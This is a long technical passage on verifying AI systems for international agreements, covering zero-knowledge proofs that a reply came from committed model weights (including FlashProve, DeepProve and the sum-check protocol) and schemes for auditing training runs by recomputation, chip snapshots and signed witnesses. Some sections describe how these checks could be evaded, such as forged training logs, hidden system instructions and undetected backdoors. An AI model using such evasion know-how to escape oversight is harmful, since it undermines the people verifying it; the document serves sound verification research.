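In later laboratory work, described in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) kept the encrypting foil but used neutrons instead of X-rays. Particular isotopes also strongly absorb slow neutrons at certain energies, and slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so the neutrons' arrival times show which isotopes are in the way. The difficulty is that a full record of arrival times contains a lot of information and requires digital equipment to collect.

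Kowitt and colleagues at MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory returned to the information barrier and built one that both sides could inspect. It contains about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each about a centimetre in size, and no software or digital chips. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within an agreed window of a few microseconds and shows the count on a row of lights. Raw detector signals, which might be sensitive, reach only 15 of the parts. The design relies on an encrypting foil of enriched uranium for the secrecy that the circuit doesn't provide.

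The test used highly enriched uranium as the genuine object and depleted uranium as the fake. The inspector would see two counts, one in a window where uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly and one in a window where neither isotope does. The ratio of the first count to the second was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted, a difference of six sigma. To guard against tampering, the inspector could supply several copies of the instrument and let the host destroy all but two. With ten copies, a particular pair of tampered copies would both survive one time in 45, though a single tampered copy would survive one time in five.

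The test conditions were favourable: the plates were flat and simple, their enrichments were at opposite extremes, and the six-sigma figure uses only the days on which the neutron source was stable. Kowitt and colleagues haven't yet tried the circuit on plutonium or on fakes with the wrong shape, and they don't settle how the parties would authenticate the detector, the cables and the power supply. Even so, a circuit of 500 visible parts is the closest anyone has come to an information barrier that both sides could understand completely.

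Other groups have proposed schemes that again depend on digital equipment, which the bubble detectors were meant to avoid. In 2025, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published an interactive zero-knowledge scheme that relies on deep learning. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) proposes running a neural network on encrypted measurements without decrypting them.

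All of these methods authenticate the objects that a host presents. Glaser and Goldston say that making sure no secret warheads exist outside the inspection system is a separate and very important problem, but they don't try to solve it. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a scheme for states to declare their warheads in cryptographic form. Such a declaration can stop a state from changing its account later, but it can't reveal a warhead that the state left out.

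## Proving that an output came from a committed model

It is easier to write proofs about an AI model than about a warhead, because a model is a list of numbers and running it is only arithmetic. The most developed proofs about models cover inference and show that a reply came from the weights a company has committed to.

Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model today has to take the provider's word for which model answered. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the output, and that the quality of the reply is not a reliable way to detect either. An inspector would have the same problem with more at stake. If an agreement let companies serve only models that an outside body had tested, a company could submit one model and serve another.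 If the company published a commitment to the tested model, testers and users could demand proofs against that same commitment, and the company could not prove a reply that only the other model would give.

The exact claim is: "the model with this commitment, run on this prompt, gives this output." Call the commitment C, the prompt x and the output y. The prover shows that it knows weights W and a random number r such that

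Commit(W, r) = C and f(W, x) = y.

W and r are the secret input. The function f is the procedure for running the model and includes everything except the weights, such as the number of layers, how they connect, how numbers are rounded and how the model picks each word. In most systems f is public, so the checker learns the model's architecture but nothing about the weights. A developer that wanted to hide the architecture too would need a proof that takes more computation.

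### From a network to equations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These lists pass through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies them by matrices of weights and applies a few nonlinear functions. Its outputs are called activations. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model uses the scores to choose the next token.

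A proof system needs all of this as equations. DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, in *Spain*, give a small example, a program that computes (a² − 4) × (b + 3c) − 2. The prover names the intermediate result d and writes two equations, each with a single multiplication:

- a × a = d + 4
- d × (b + 3c) = output + 2

For the inputs 3, 2 and −1, d is 5 and the output is −7. Anyone who has all five numbers can check the equations, and no other output satisfies them. A proof for a language model shows that billions of intermediate results satisfy equations like these, while the prover keeps those results secret.

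The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, usually the remainders after division by a large prime q. If q were 101, −1 would become 100 and −7 would become 94, and both equations would still hold. A field suits proofs because its arithmetic needs no rounding and every number except zero has an exact inverse. The random tests that make proofs short also depend on this exactness.

Comparisons are awkward, though, because the remainders wrap around. Asking whether 94 is larger than 5 makes no sense. To prove that one 32-bit number is at least as large as another, the prover usually writes their difference as 32 bits. One equation per bit shows that it is 0 or 1, and one more shows that the bits together represent the difference. This takes 33 equations, whereas an ordinary processor can compare the numbers in one instruction.

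### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that checking a matrix product takes far fewer operations than computing one.

Let X hold the activations, with rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), and let W hold the weights, with rows (5, 1) and (2, 6). Their product Y has rows (16, 20) and (13, 25). A cheating prover claims the last entry is 26. The checker picks two random numbers, say r = (7, 3), and multiplies by them instead of multiplying the matrices together.

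| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| W times r | (38, 32) |
| X times that result | (172, 166) |
| True product times r | (172, 166) |
| False product times r | (172, 169) |

The last line doesn't match the second, so the checker rejects the claim. A false product passes only if the errors in every row cancel out when multiplied by the random numbers. For any wrong entry, once the other random numbers are fixed, only one of the q possible values of the number that multiplies it makes the errors in its row cancel. If q is a 61-bit prime, the chance that a false product passes is less than one in 10¹⁸.

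The prover has to commit to the product before it learns r. If it knew r would be (7, 3), it could claim a second row of (16, 18), which is wrong in both entries but also gives 166.

Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications, while checking the product with Freivalds' test takes about 50 million. The checker can't run the test because it requires reading the weights, which are secret. Instead, the prover can run the test and prove that it passed, as DeStefano and colleagues do for matrix products in GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

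*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* uses a similar test that needs only one random number, z. The test multiplies the entries of the product by successive powers of z and adds the results. With z = 2, the true product gives 16 + 2×20 + 4×13 + 8×25 = 308. The prover can get the same total directly from X and W, without computing their product, as (2 + 4×1)(5 + 2×1) + (3 + 4×4)(2 + 2×6) = 308. The false product gives 316. For the larger matrices, this method cuts the number of equations from about 69 billion to about 34 million.

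### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' test still requires someone to go through whole matrices. The sum-check protocol leaves that work to the prover, so the checker has only a few numbers to check. Most provers for large models are built on sum-check, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

The protocol proves that a long sum has a claimed value, and every entry in a matrix product is a sum. The top-left entry above is 2×5 + 3×2 = 16. The prover replaces the first factors, 2 and 3, with the line 2 + t, which equals 2 when t is 0 and 3 when t is 1. It replaces the second factors, 5 and 2, with the line 5 − 3t, which equals 5 when t is 0 and 2 when t is 1. The prover then multiplies the two lines and sends the resulting polynomial, 10 − t − 3t².

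The checker first confirms that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 10 and 6, add to 16. It then picks a random t, say 4, where the polynomial equals −42. Finally, it confirms that the two lines' values at t = 4, which are 6 and −7, multiply to −42. The prover can establish those two values by opening its commitments at that one point.

If the prover had claimed that the sum was 17, it would have needed a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 17, such as 10 − 3t². At t = 4, this polynomial gives −38 instead of −42. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so a false claim passes the round with probability at most 2/q.

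Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds and a sum of a trillion terms takes 40. In each round, the prover has to go through all the remaining terms, but the checker receives only one short polynomial.

The prover covers a whole network by working backwards from the output. Sum-check turns a claim about one layer's outputs into a claim about its weights and its inputs at a random point. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the process repeats until it reaches the prompt, which the checker has. The checker tests the claims about weights against the published commitment. The messages in this basic version would gradually reveal information about the weights, so zero-knowledge versions mask the messages with random values.

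### Lookup tables for the nonlinear steps

If a network only multiplied matrices, all its layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. The nonlinear functions between the multiplications prevent this, but they involve exponentials, square roots and comparisons, which all take many field equations to express.

The usual solution is for the two sides to agree in advance on a lookup table that lists every allowed input to a function with its correct output. A function of one 16-bit integer needs 65,536 rows. The prover then shows that every input–output pair it used appears in the table, without revealing which rows it used.

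A common method is to encode each pair as a single number. Suppose the prover used pairs encoded as 5, 5 and 8. It states in a hidden form that it used the table row encoded as 5 twice and the one encoded as 8 once, and then the checker picks a random number v. The sum over the pairs used, 1/(v − 5) + 1/(v − 5) + 1/(v − 8), must equal the sum over the table, 2/(v − 5) + 1/(v − 8). If the prover used a pair that isn't in the table, the sums will almost certainly differ, because that pair's term has no match in the table's sum. Sum-check can prove both sides because they are sums.

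Some steps need no table of their own because their answers are easy to check. Many models keep activations in a normal range by dividing them by the square root of their average square. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* has the prover supply this root as a whole number and prove that it is correct. For example, the squares of the activations 3, 5, 6 and 8 add up to 134, and dividing by 4 gives 33 with a remainder of 2. The scheme adds 1 to avoid dividing by zero, giving 34. The prover supplies 5, and the proof shows that 34 lies between 5² and 6².

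### Why the proved model is a rounded one

Lookup tables need a limited number of possible inputs, and fields have no fractions in the ordinary sense. But AI chips work in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each step. Nearly all current systems therefore convert the model to integers before constructing a proof.

The conversion multiplies each weight and activation by a power of two and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. With a multiplier of 256, a weight of 0.7183 becomes 184, which stands for 0.71875. When the model multiplies two converted numbers, the product includes the multiplier twice, so the prover has to divide by 256 and round again, and each rounding needs its own small proof. The field must also be big enough that no sum exceeds q and wraps around. A sum of 4,096 products of 8-bit integers can reach about 67 million,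 which fits easily in a 31-bit field.

The proof therefore covers a slightly different model from the floating-point one a company normally serves. The difference usually has little effect on quality, and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant loss of accuracy. But when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can decide which ranks higher, and once one token in the reply differs, the rest may differ too.

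A model as normally served can run different computations on the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models give varying answers to the same prompt even when they always choose the highest-scoring token. Part of the reason is that floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how it groups incoming requests.

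A provider under an agreement could serve the integer version to everyone, so that the proofs match the replies exactly. Or it could serve the usual version and prove the integer one afterwards, but then some honest replies would fail to match, and the two sides would have to agree on how many mismatches to tolerate. The first option seems much better for verification, since a provider could hide some cheating within any tolerance, but it would require companies to change how they run their products.

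### Proofs for real-number arithmetic

DeStefano and colleagues at New York University built a system called Spain in 2026. Numerical programs contain rounding errors anyway, so Spain proves that each equation holds to within a small error ε instead of exactly.

This makes the equations much shorter. Checking that z is x divided by y takes one equation, which requires y × z to be approximately x. To show that x is at least y, the prover supplies a number t whose square is approximately x − y. No real number has a negative square, so such a t exists only if x is at least y, give or take ε. That one equation replaces the 33 needed for a 32-bit comparison.

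Sum-check still needs a finite field and an exact claim. Spain's prover first commits to all its numbers as fractions, then adds up the squared errors of all the equations and sends the total. If the total is no more than ε², no single error can exceed ε. The checker then chooses a large random prime, and the two sides use sum-check to prove the total in the field defined by that prime. Choosing the prime after the commitment keeps the prover from picking false values that happen to look right in that field.

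However, an honest prover has to be more precise than the guarantee requires, because many small errors can add up. With 67 million equations, each error has to be about 8,000 times smaller than ε. In the GPT-2 test, DeStefano and colleagues ran the model in quadruple precision, which has about 34 significant digits, while AI chips typically use two to four. Spain therefore avoids the integer version, but it still proves a different computation from the one the chips normally run.

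Spain needed 42 million equations for one pass of GPT-2 over 32 tokens, compared with 22.6 billion for a general method that encodes floating-point logic bit by bit. Proving took 750 seconds on one processor core, about 11,000 times as long as running the model. zkGPT, an earlier system designed for GPT-2 alone, took 64 seconds. But Spain works for any numerical program, and its checking time stays at around 78 seconds whether it covers one pass or sixteen. Spain isn't zero-knowledge, so a developer who wants to keep its weights secret couldn't use it as it stands.

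### From toy networks to large models

Proofs of inference began with tiny models and have quickly scaled to larger ones. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, January 2023) compared six general proof systems on simple networks of a few fully connected layers, and argued for building a prover specifically for AI. ZKML, a 2024 system from Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois, automatically translated ordinary model files into equations and could handle a cut-down GPT-2.

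zkLLM, also from 2024, reached models with 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). It used a graphics processor, or GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Xia and colleagues list its time as 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes.

A model writes a reply one token at a time, running a pass over the text so far to choose each token, so proving each pass separately would take 500 proofs for a 500-token reply. DeepProve avoids this by waiting until the reply is complete. The model can then process the whole text in one pass, and the proof only has to show that each token was the right choice given those before it.

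Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, which has 270 million parameters. Spreading the work over several machines raises the best figure to 1,855 tokens per minute. Another 2026 system, zkAgent, takes about 0.3 seconds per generated token for GPT-2.

These were still very small models. In August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced results for Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results and lists a 16,000-token window and integer rounding in the matrix products as temporary limits. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November, went up to 400 billion parameters.

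| System | Test model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 2.6 | Under 200 kB | – |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | Server processor | 1.5 | 88 kB | 5.8 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | Server processor | 2.9 | – | 1–3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Server processor | 1.4 | – | 1–3.7 s |
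| zkAgent | GPT-2, 124 million | Server processor | 3.3 | – | – |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 | 4.6–8.3 MB | – |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU | 110 | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s |

Most of the figures come from each system's own developers, and Xia and colleagues warn that such results aren't directly comparable, because the systems differ in security level, rounding and input length. The systems also count tokens differently, with zkLLM counting every token the model reads and zkAgent counting only those it writes. DeStefano and colleagues measured the figures in zkGPT's last two columns on a single core. Still, the trend is too large to be explained by differences in counting. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen, of the Illinois group, on how the gap between proving and running has narrowed over two years, and calls real-time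 proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

Xia and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. AI chips get their speed from circuits that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, so until recently proving left those circuits unused. The prover also has to keep and commit to every intermediate result, which an ordinary run discards almost immediately. With large models or long texts, this data can exceed the chip's memory, and the prover loses more time moving it in and out.

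### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers from several other institutions, including EPFL and MIT. The test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, is a mixture of experts. Each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, so only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters are active for any one token. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the prover's work depends only on the active parameters, which is largely why proving a model of this size was feasible. Like DeepProve, FlashProve works on finished replies. It loads the weights from ordinary memory piece by piece, so one GPU with 80 gigabytes is enough.

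The provider first has to commit to the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that this takes about 39 minutes per model and that the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. A single GPU would need almost five years to prove that many, so the time spent committing hardly matters.

Most of the speed comes from batching. With 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each, the prover takes about 221 to 226 seconds, or 110 tokens per second. With one request at a time, it processes only 17 tokens per second, which is slower than Attestable's 53, although Attestable's test model has more active parameters. Batching probably helps because it spreads the work of opening the commitments to the fixed weights over more tokens, as a longer text also would. In another system, which proves small updates to a model, Xia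 and colleagues found that this work hardly changed as the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens.

The rate of 110 tokens per second counts all 1,024 tokens of a request, including the prompt, so it does not measure how fast the model produces new text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) states that each proof verified one token computed from a context of 1,024. If so, the tests confirmed a new token about every nine seconds. Extending the proof to every token in a reply should take little extra computation, because the same pass already computes nearly everything needed.

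Checking a proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one, so a checker with many proofs would finish sooner by giving each its own thread. The checker needs no GPU and never handles the model's weights, but the proofs are large. A million of them would fill about 19 terabytes, while the text of the replies would fit on a memory stick.

FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference on average, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. Anthropic measured this against vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running the same model on eight H100s. The overhead is far below the five or six orders of magnitude typical for proofs of general programs. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only one earlier system had proved this model, and that it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000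 tokens. At FlashProve's rate, the same number of tokens would take about nine seconds.

A company that kept 1,000 GPUs busy answering prompts would need at least 70,000 more to prove that every reply came from the committed model, so in practice it could prove only a sample.

The prototype is also more limited than a commercial service. It accepts requests of up to 1,024 tokens, or around 750 English words, while commercial models accept far longer texts. The proof covers an integer version of the model and assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Most services instead pick among the likely tokens at random, which is harder to prove because a provider could keep drawing random numbers until it got a reply it liked. The proof would have to fix those numbers in advance, for example by deriving them from a value that both sides helped to choose.

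Anthropic describes the work as intermediate progress, and the prototype isn't ready for use in a treaty. The release also includes a slower reference checker with machine-checked proofs of soundness. The prototype shows that proving inference for a large model now takes at most about 100 times the resources needed to run it. The integer arithmetic and the short context look like engineering problems, although nobody has yet shown how this overhead changes at 100,000 tokens.

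### Safety, training and the rest of the data centre

A valid proof shows that an output came from the committed weights, but the output can still be false, and the model can still be one that helps people build weapons. Proofs become useful for safety once someone has tested the committed model. Testers could demand a proof with each answer, and users could later demand proofs against the same commitment, to confirm that they are using the model that was tested. Somebody still has to run good tests and decide which commitments to approve. Warhead verification has a similar problem, because matching an item to a reference warhead is informative only if the reference is genuine.

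The proof also doesn't show where the weights came from. The same weights would pass whether the developer trained them within an agreed limit, exceeded that limit or copied them from a competitor. Verifying claims about training requires proofs of the training itself, which take far more computation.

Even for a single reply, the proof's scope depends on what the specification counts as the prompt. Providers usually add instructions before the user's text, and other software may filter or rewrite the model's output. If the claim covers only the model, a provider could change the system's behaviour through hidden instructions and still produce valid proofs. To prevent this, the provider would also have to commit to those instructions, and the claim would have to cover any later filtering or rewriting.

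Finally, a proof shows that certain weights and a certain prompt lead to a certain output, but not which machine did the computation or when. Among the uses that Anthropic proposes, Razzaq lists letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference, in support of rules on the pace of AI development. A regulator could not confirm this from the proofs alone, because they don't rule out undeclared work on other chips. It would also need to know how many chips there are and how much of their time the proved replies account for.

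## Checking a training run by recomputing parts of it

A checker can find out where a set of weights came from by repeating some of the training. The developer (the prover) logs the training run, and the checker reruns randomly chosen stretches of it and compares the results with the log. The only cryptography this needs is a commitment, and the checker mainly needs computing power to rerun those stretches.

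Training suits this approach because it consists of separate steps. In each step, a program measures the model's average error on a batch of examples, called the loss, and works out how fast the loss would change as each weight changes, called the gradient. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest form,

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

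If the learning rate is 0.01, a training step changes a weight of 0.70 with a gradient of 2 to 0.68. The result depends only on the state before the step, the batch and the settings, so a checker can test step 50,000 without repeating the 49,999 steps before it.

Besides the weights, the state includes the running averages that the training method keeps for each weight, the position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule, and the state of the random number generator (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *ReplayAudit*). The developer saves all this in snapshots at regular intervals and commits to the snapshots, the batches and the settings. The checker chooses what to recompute only after these commitments are made, just as the coin toss in the square-root proof comes after the opening number.

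The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many steps are false. In a run of 200 steps, Xia and colleagues calculate that a checker who picks ten has a 5% chance of hitting a single false step and a 41% chance of hitting at least one of ten. Checking a long run takes relatively little computation, because the number of checks needed depends on the share of steps that are false, not the length of the run. If 1% of the steps are false, about 230 random checks give a 90% chance of finding one, whether the run has 10,000 steps or a million. Steps after a false one can still pass, because the developer may have computed them correctly from the wrong weights. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching a developer who used banned data throughout a run than one who used it in a few steps.

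A checker can also focus on steps that look odd in the log, such as those where the loss jumps suddenly. In tests on a small model, this cut the time for an audit by 49% and 67% when the false steps used four times the declared learning rate. When the false steps had skipped the update, they didn't stand out, and the audit took 38% longer than one that chose steps purely at random. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks in each audit using knowledge of which steps were false, which a real checker would not have.

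### Why an honest rerun gives different weights

An honest developer's log may not match a rerun exactly, partly because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition. The same effect can make a served model's answers vary. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in an order that depends on the type of chip. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further differences. Some chips round once when computing a × b + c and others round twice, some treat numbers very close to zero as zero, and different chips draw different random numbers from the same seed. In an example from *Hawkeye* (2026), one NVIDIA chip returns 0 and another returns 0.0020 for the same calculation.

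In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so small differences between a run and its rerun grow. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) measured this by retraining a small image classifier with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The error, as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models, was about 0.001 after repeating one step and 0.955 after repeating all 78,000. A checker who can't make runs repeat exactly therefore has to recompute short stretches and accept a near match.

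### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues built their scheme around this near match. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check work done on other people's computers. A proof-of-learning is a log that contains the weights at regular intervals, the settings, and a record of which examples the developer used at each step, with their hashes. The checker first tests whether the starting weights look random. In each pass through the data, it then recomputes the stretches in which the weights changed most, and accepts a stretch if

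distance(recomputed weights, logged weights) ≤ δ.

The threshold δ must be larger than any error an honest rerun produces and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. It depends on the chips, the model and the length of the stretch, so rivals would have to agree on it before the run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a later scheme for auditing fine-tuning, reports that longer stretches reduce the developer's hashing work but let larger errors build up.

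Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much computing as training, because working backwards from finished weights requires no less computing than training forwards. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later work produced false logs that pass the checks and take little computing to make. A log that passes is evidence of training, but the scheme is not sound in the cryptographic sense, since the original argument covered only certain ways of cheating.

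### Proof of training data

An agreement between rivals needs a stronger guarantee than an ownership dispute does. Proof-of-learning was meant to stop cheats who want to use less compute than an honest developer, but a state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use more. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) aims to cover that case too. It defines a proof of training data as a protocol for convincing a checker that particular data produced a given set of weights.

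The protocol first has the developer hash every training example and combine the hashes with a short number of its own choice to produce a seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character of one example changes the whole order, so it is hard to take a finished model and construct a false data set that fits it.

The checker then relies on the fact that a model briefly fits the examples it has just seen best. The memorization score of an example is the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on that example. If the held-out loss is 3.2 and the loss on the example is 2.9, the score is 0.3. On average, scores peak at the first snapshot after the model has trained on the examples, then fade. The checker computes scores for 1% of the examples in each stretch and checks whether they peak at the snapshots expected from the log. This only requires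 running the model, and Choi and colleagues estimate that it takes 1.3% of the training compute for a whole run. The checker recomputes only the stretches that look suspicious.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, which they trained for 18,000 steps with 18 snapshots, and on published snapshots of models with up to a billion parameters. The scores distinguished honest stretches from ones in which the developer had left out as little as 5% of the declared data. The scores can't reveal undeclared data, because the checker has no examples of it to score. But when the researchers added undeclared data to a single stretch, either 5% computer code or 50% ordinary text, the weights moved unusually far, and recomputing the stretch confirmed the mismatch. They say that modest additions to a few stretches would escape detection, so the method can't rule out a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour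 that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger.

The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training examples during training, so nobody can hash them in advance. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily for frontier models, so this gap is much bigger than it was in 2023.

### Snapshots taken by the chips

A developer can hand over a perfect log of one training run without disclosing another. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed having chips keep records that inspectors could compare with the developer's logs. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause it, copy the part of the model in its memory to the developer's storage, and keep a hash of the copy. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. For each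 hash, the developer would have to produce a training log that leads to the hashed weights.

Inspectors need to check only a few chips if the forbidden run is large. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and the limit is about 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, reaching the limit takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 3,800 chips working for a month. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have at least one by the end of the month. An inspector who picks one of the 100,000 chips at random therefore has a 3.6% chance of finding incriminating evidence, and 63 picks a month raise the chance to 90%. Snapshots taken before the run reaches the limit don't show a violation, so this calculation applies to runs that reach about twice the limit. For ten million faster chips worldwide, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 230 inspectors,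 compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The developer would give the inspectors only hashes of the logs. Both sides would set up a neutral cluster, a group of chips that they both trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would load the data and weights onto the cluster, which would check them against the hashes and recompute parts of the training run. The inspectors would learn only whether the checks had passed.

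The chip part of this plan remains a proposal. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) counts on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms for verifying a treaty. He cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. Most of the recent progress has come from software that makes training runs repeatable or records them as they happen.

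### Making a run repeat exactly

Xia and colleagues rejected a tolerance for their audits because small deviations, each within the threshold, can add up to a real change in the model. Exact repetition prevents this and lets the checker compare two short hashes instead of two full sets of weights.

In 2021, exactly repeating a training run was not yet practical. The standard deterministic settings only halved the error in Jia and colleagues' full rerun, slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. In 2026, Xia and colleagues recomputed 2,100 training steps on language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched to the last bit. Accuracy stayed within about a hundredth of a percentage point of that from ordinary training, but training was slower, especially on longer texts.

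| Tokens per example | Extra time per step, 1.5 billion parameters | Extra time per step, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 17% | 13% |
| 1,024 | 37% | 25% |
| 2,048 | 77% | 50% |

Nearly all of this comes from forcing the chip to do its arithmetic in a fixed way. Hashing and saving the log added less than 1%. The tests covered a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. The checker needed the same type of chip and the same software as the developer.

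Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, removed the need for matching chips. Their library adds numbers in the same order and rounds them the same way on every machine, and it computes each random number directly from the seed and its position. They used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters and published the data, the code and a snapshot for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. Replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so they ask many volunteers to check different steps until every step is covered. Full coverage would catch even a single false step, which random sampling usually misses. But the library is somewhat slower, because chips add numbers faster in the order that suits their design.

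Another approach leaves the training unchanged and has the checker do the extra work. *Hawkeye* reproduces the GPU's matrix arithmetic, including its rounding, on an ordinary processor. *TAO* (2025), written for inference, still allows small numerical differences but sets a separate limit for each operation, which should allow less undetected cheating than one loose limit on the final result.

### Training Witnesses

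Saving and moving full snapshots is slow, and hard to do often when a model fills terabytes. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid most of this by recomputing steps on the developer's own machine during the run.

A recording program runs alongside the training. Before and after each step, it records a short fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the rest of the state, and hashes of the batch. It signs each entry and includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an earlier entry without breaking the chain. After recording a step's result, it uses a random number derived from the record so far to decide whether to replay the step. It replays about 1% of steps from their original inputs and compares the results. The finished record, called a witness, goes to the checker, who can test it on one processor core without redoing any training.

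To make the fingerprint quick enough to compute at every step, the program multiplies each matrix of weights by a much narrower fixed matrix and hashes the result. For a row of three weights, 4, 7 and 2, a single column of 1, 2 and 3 gives 4 + 14 + 6 = 24. Changing only one weight always changes the total, so at least two must change for it to stay at 24. With 50 columns instead of one, at least 51 weights in a row must change for the fingerprint to stay the same, which gives the replay more chances to find the change.

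Liu and Sharma trained models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, split across two H100 GPUs, recording and replaying took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. They altered the training data by replacing, adding or removing text, and the system caught almost every change that earlier research had found large enough to affect a model's behaviour. Choi and colleagues' method did not reliably detect added text in the same tests. Deliberate attempts to change the model without disturbing the fingerprint failed unless they badly damaged the model's ordinary output.

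These tests spread the altered text evenly over the run, which gives random replays many chances to find it. When 1% of steps are replayed, the program has a 63% chance of picking at least one false step if there are 100, but only a 1% chance if there is just one. The system's theorem is weaker than the experiments. For the smallest changes that can escape the fingerprint in a 2-billion-parameter model, the chance of detection it guarantees is less than one in a million per step. Judging by the experiments, such changes may be too small to matter, but Liu and Sharma have not proved this.

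The system must also stop the developer, who controls the machine running the recording program, from faking the program's signatures. The security proofs assume that this part of the program comes with a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. The version that Liu and Sharma timed instead hides its keys in deliberately scrambled code, which they assume the developer can't extract, copy or change. That may be good enough for their proposed use, a public leaderboard of research models, but it is a poor fit for rival states, which would want software that both sides can read in full.

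The checker also needs the complete starting state. This reveals little when training begins from random weights, but a developer who fine-tunes an existing model must hand over that model. The record also lets anyone with a passage of text test whether the developer trained on it. Researchers may welcome this, but a company that treats its choice of data as a trade secret probably would not.

### Somewhere to open the data

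Recomputing a training step requires the actual weights and training examples, so every scheme of this kind must give some person or machine access to them. Xia and colleagues let the auditor inspect everything, which works when a customer is checking a hired provider but not when the auditor is a rival. Donaghy and colleagues publish everything. Shavit's neutral cluster hides the weights and examples from the inspectors, but each side has to be sure that the other has not tampered with the cluster, and its chips must be able to reproduce the developer's training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) does the checking in an isolated part of a processor, which secretly picks steps, recomputes them and compares the results within a tolerance. That part is much slower than the GPU, so it can check only occasionally, and both sides have to trust the chip's maker.

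With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer would generate the proof on its own machines and share nothing else, so nobody else would need to see the weights or the data.

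## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Researchers use "proof of training" to mean either a proof that the developer carried out every training step as declared or a proof that the finished model gets a certain score on inputs the checker chose. Only the first kind can show that a training run stayed within a limit on computing power.

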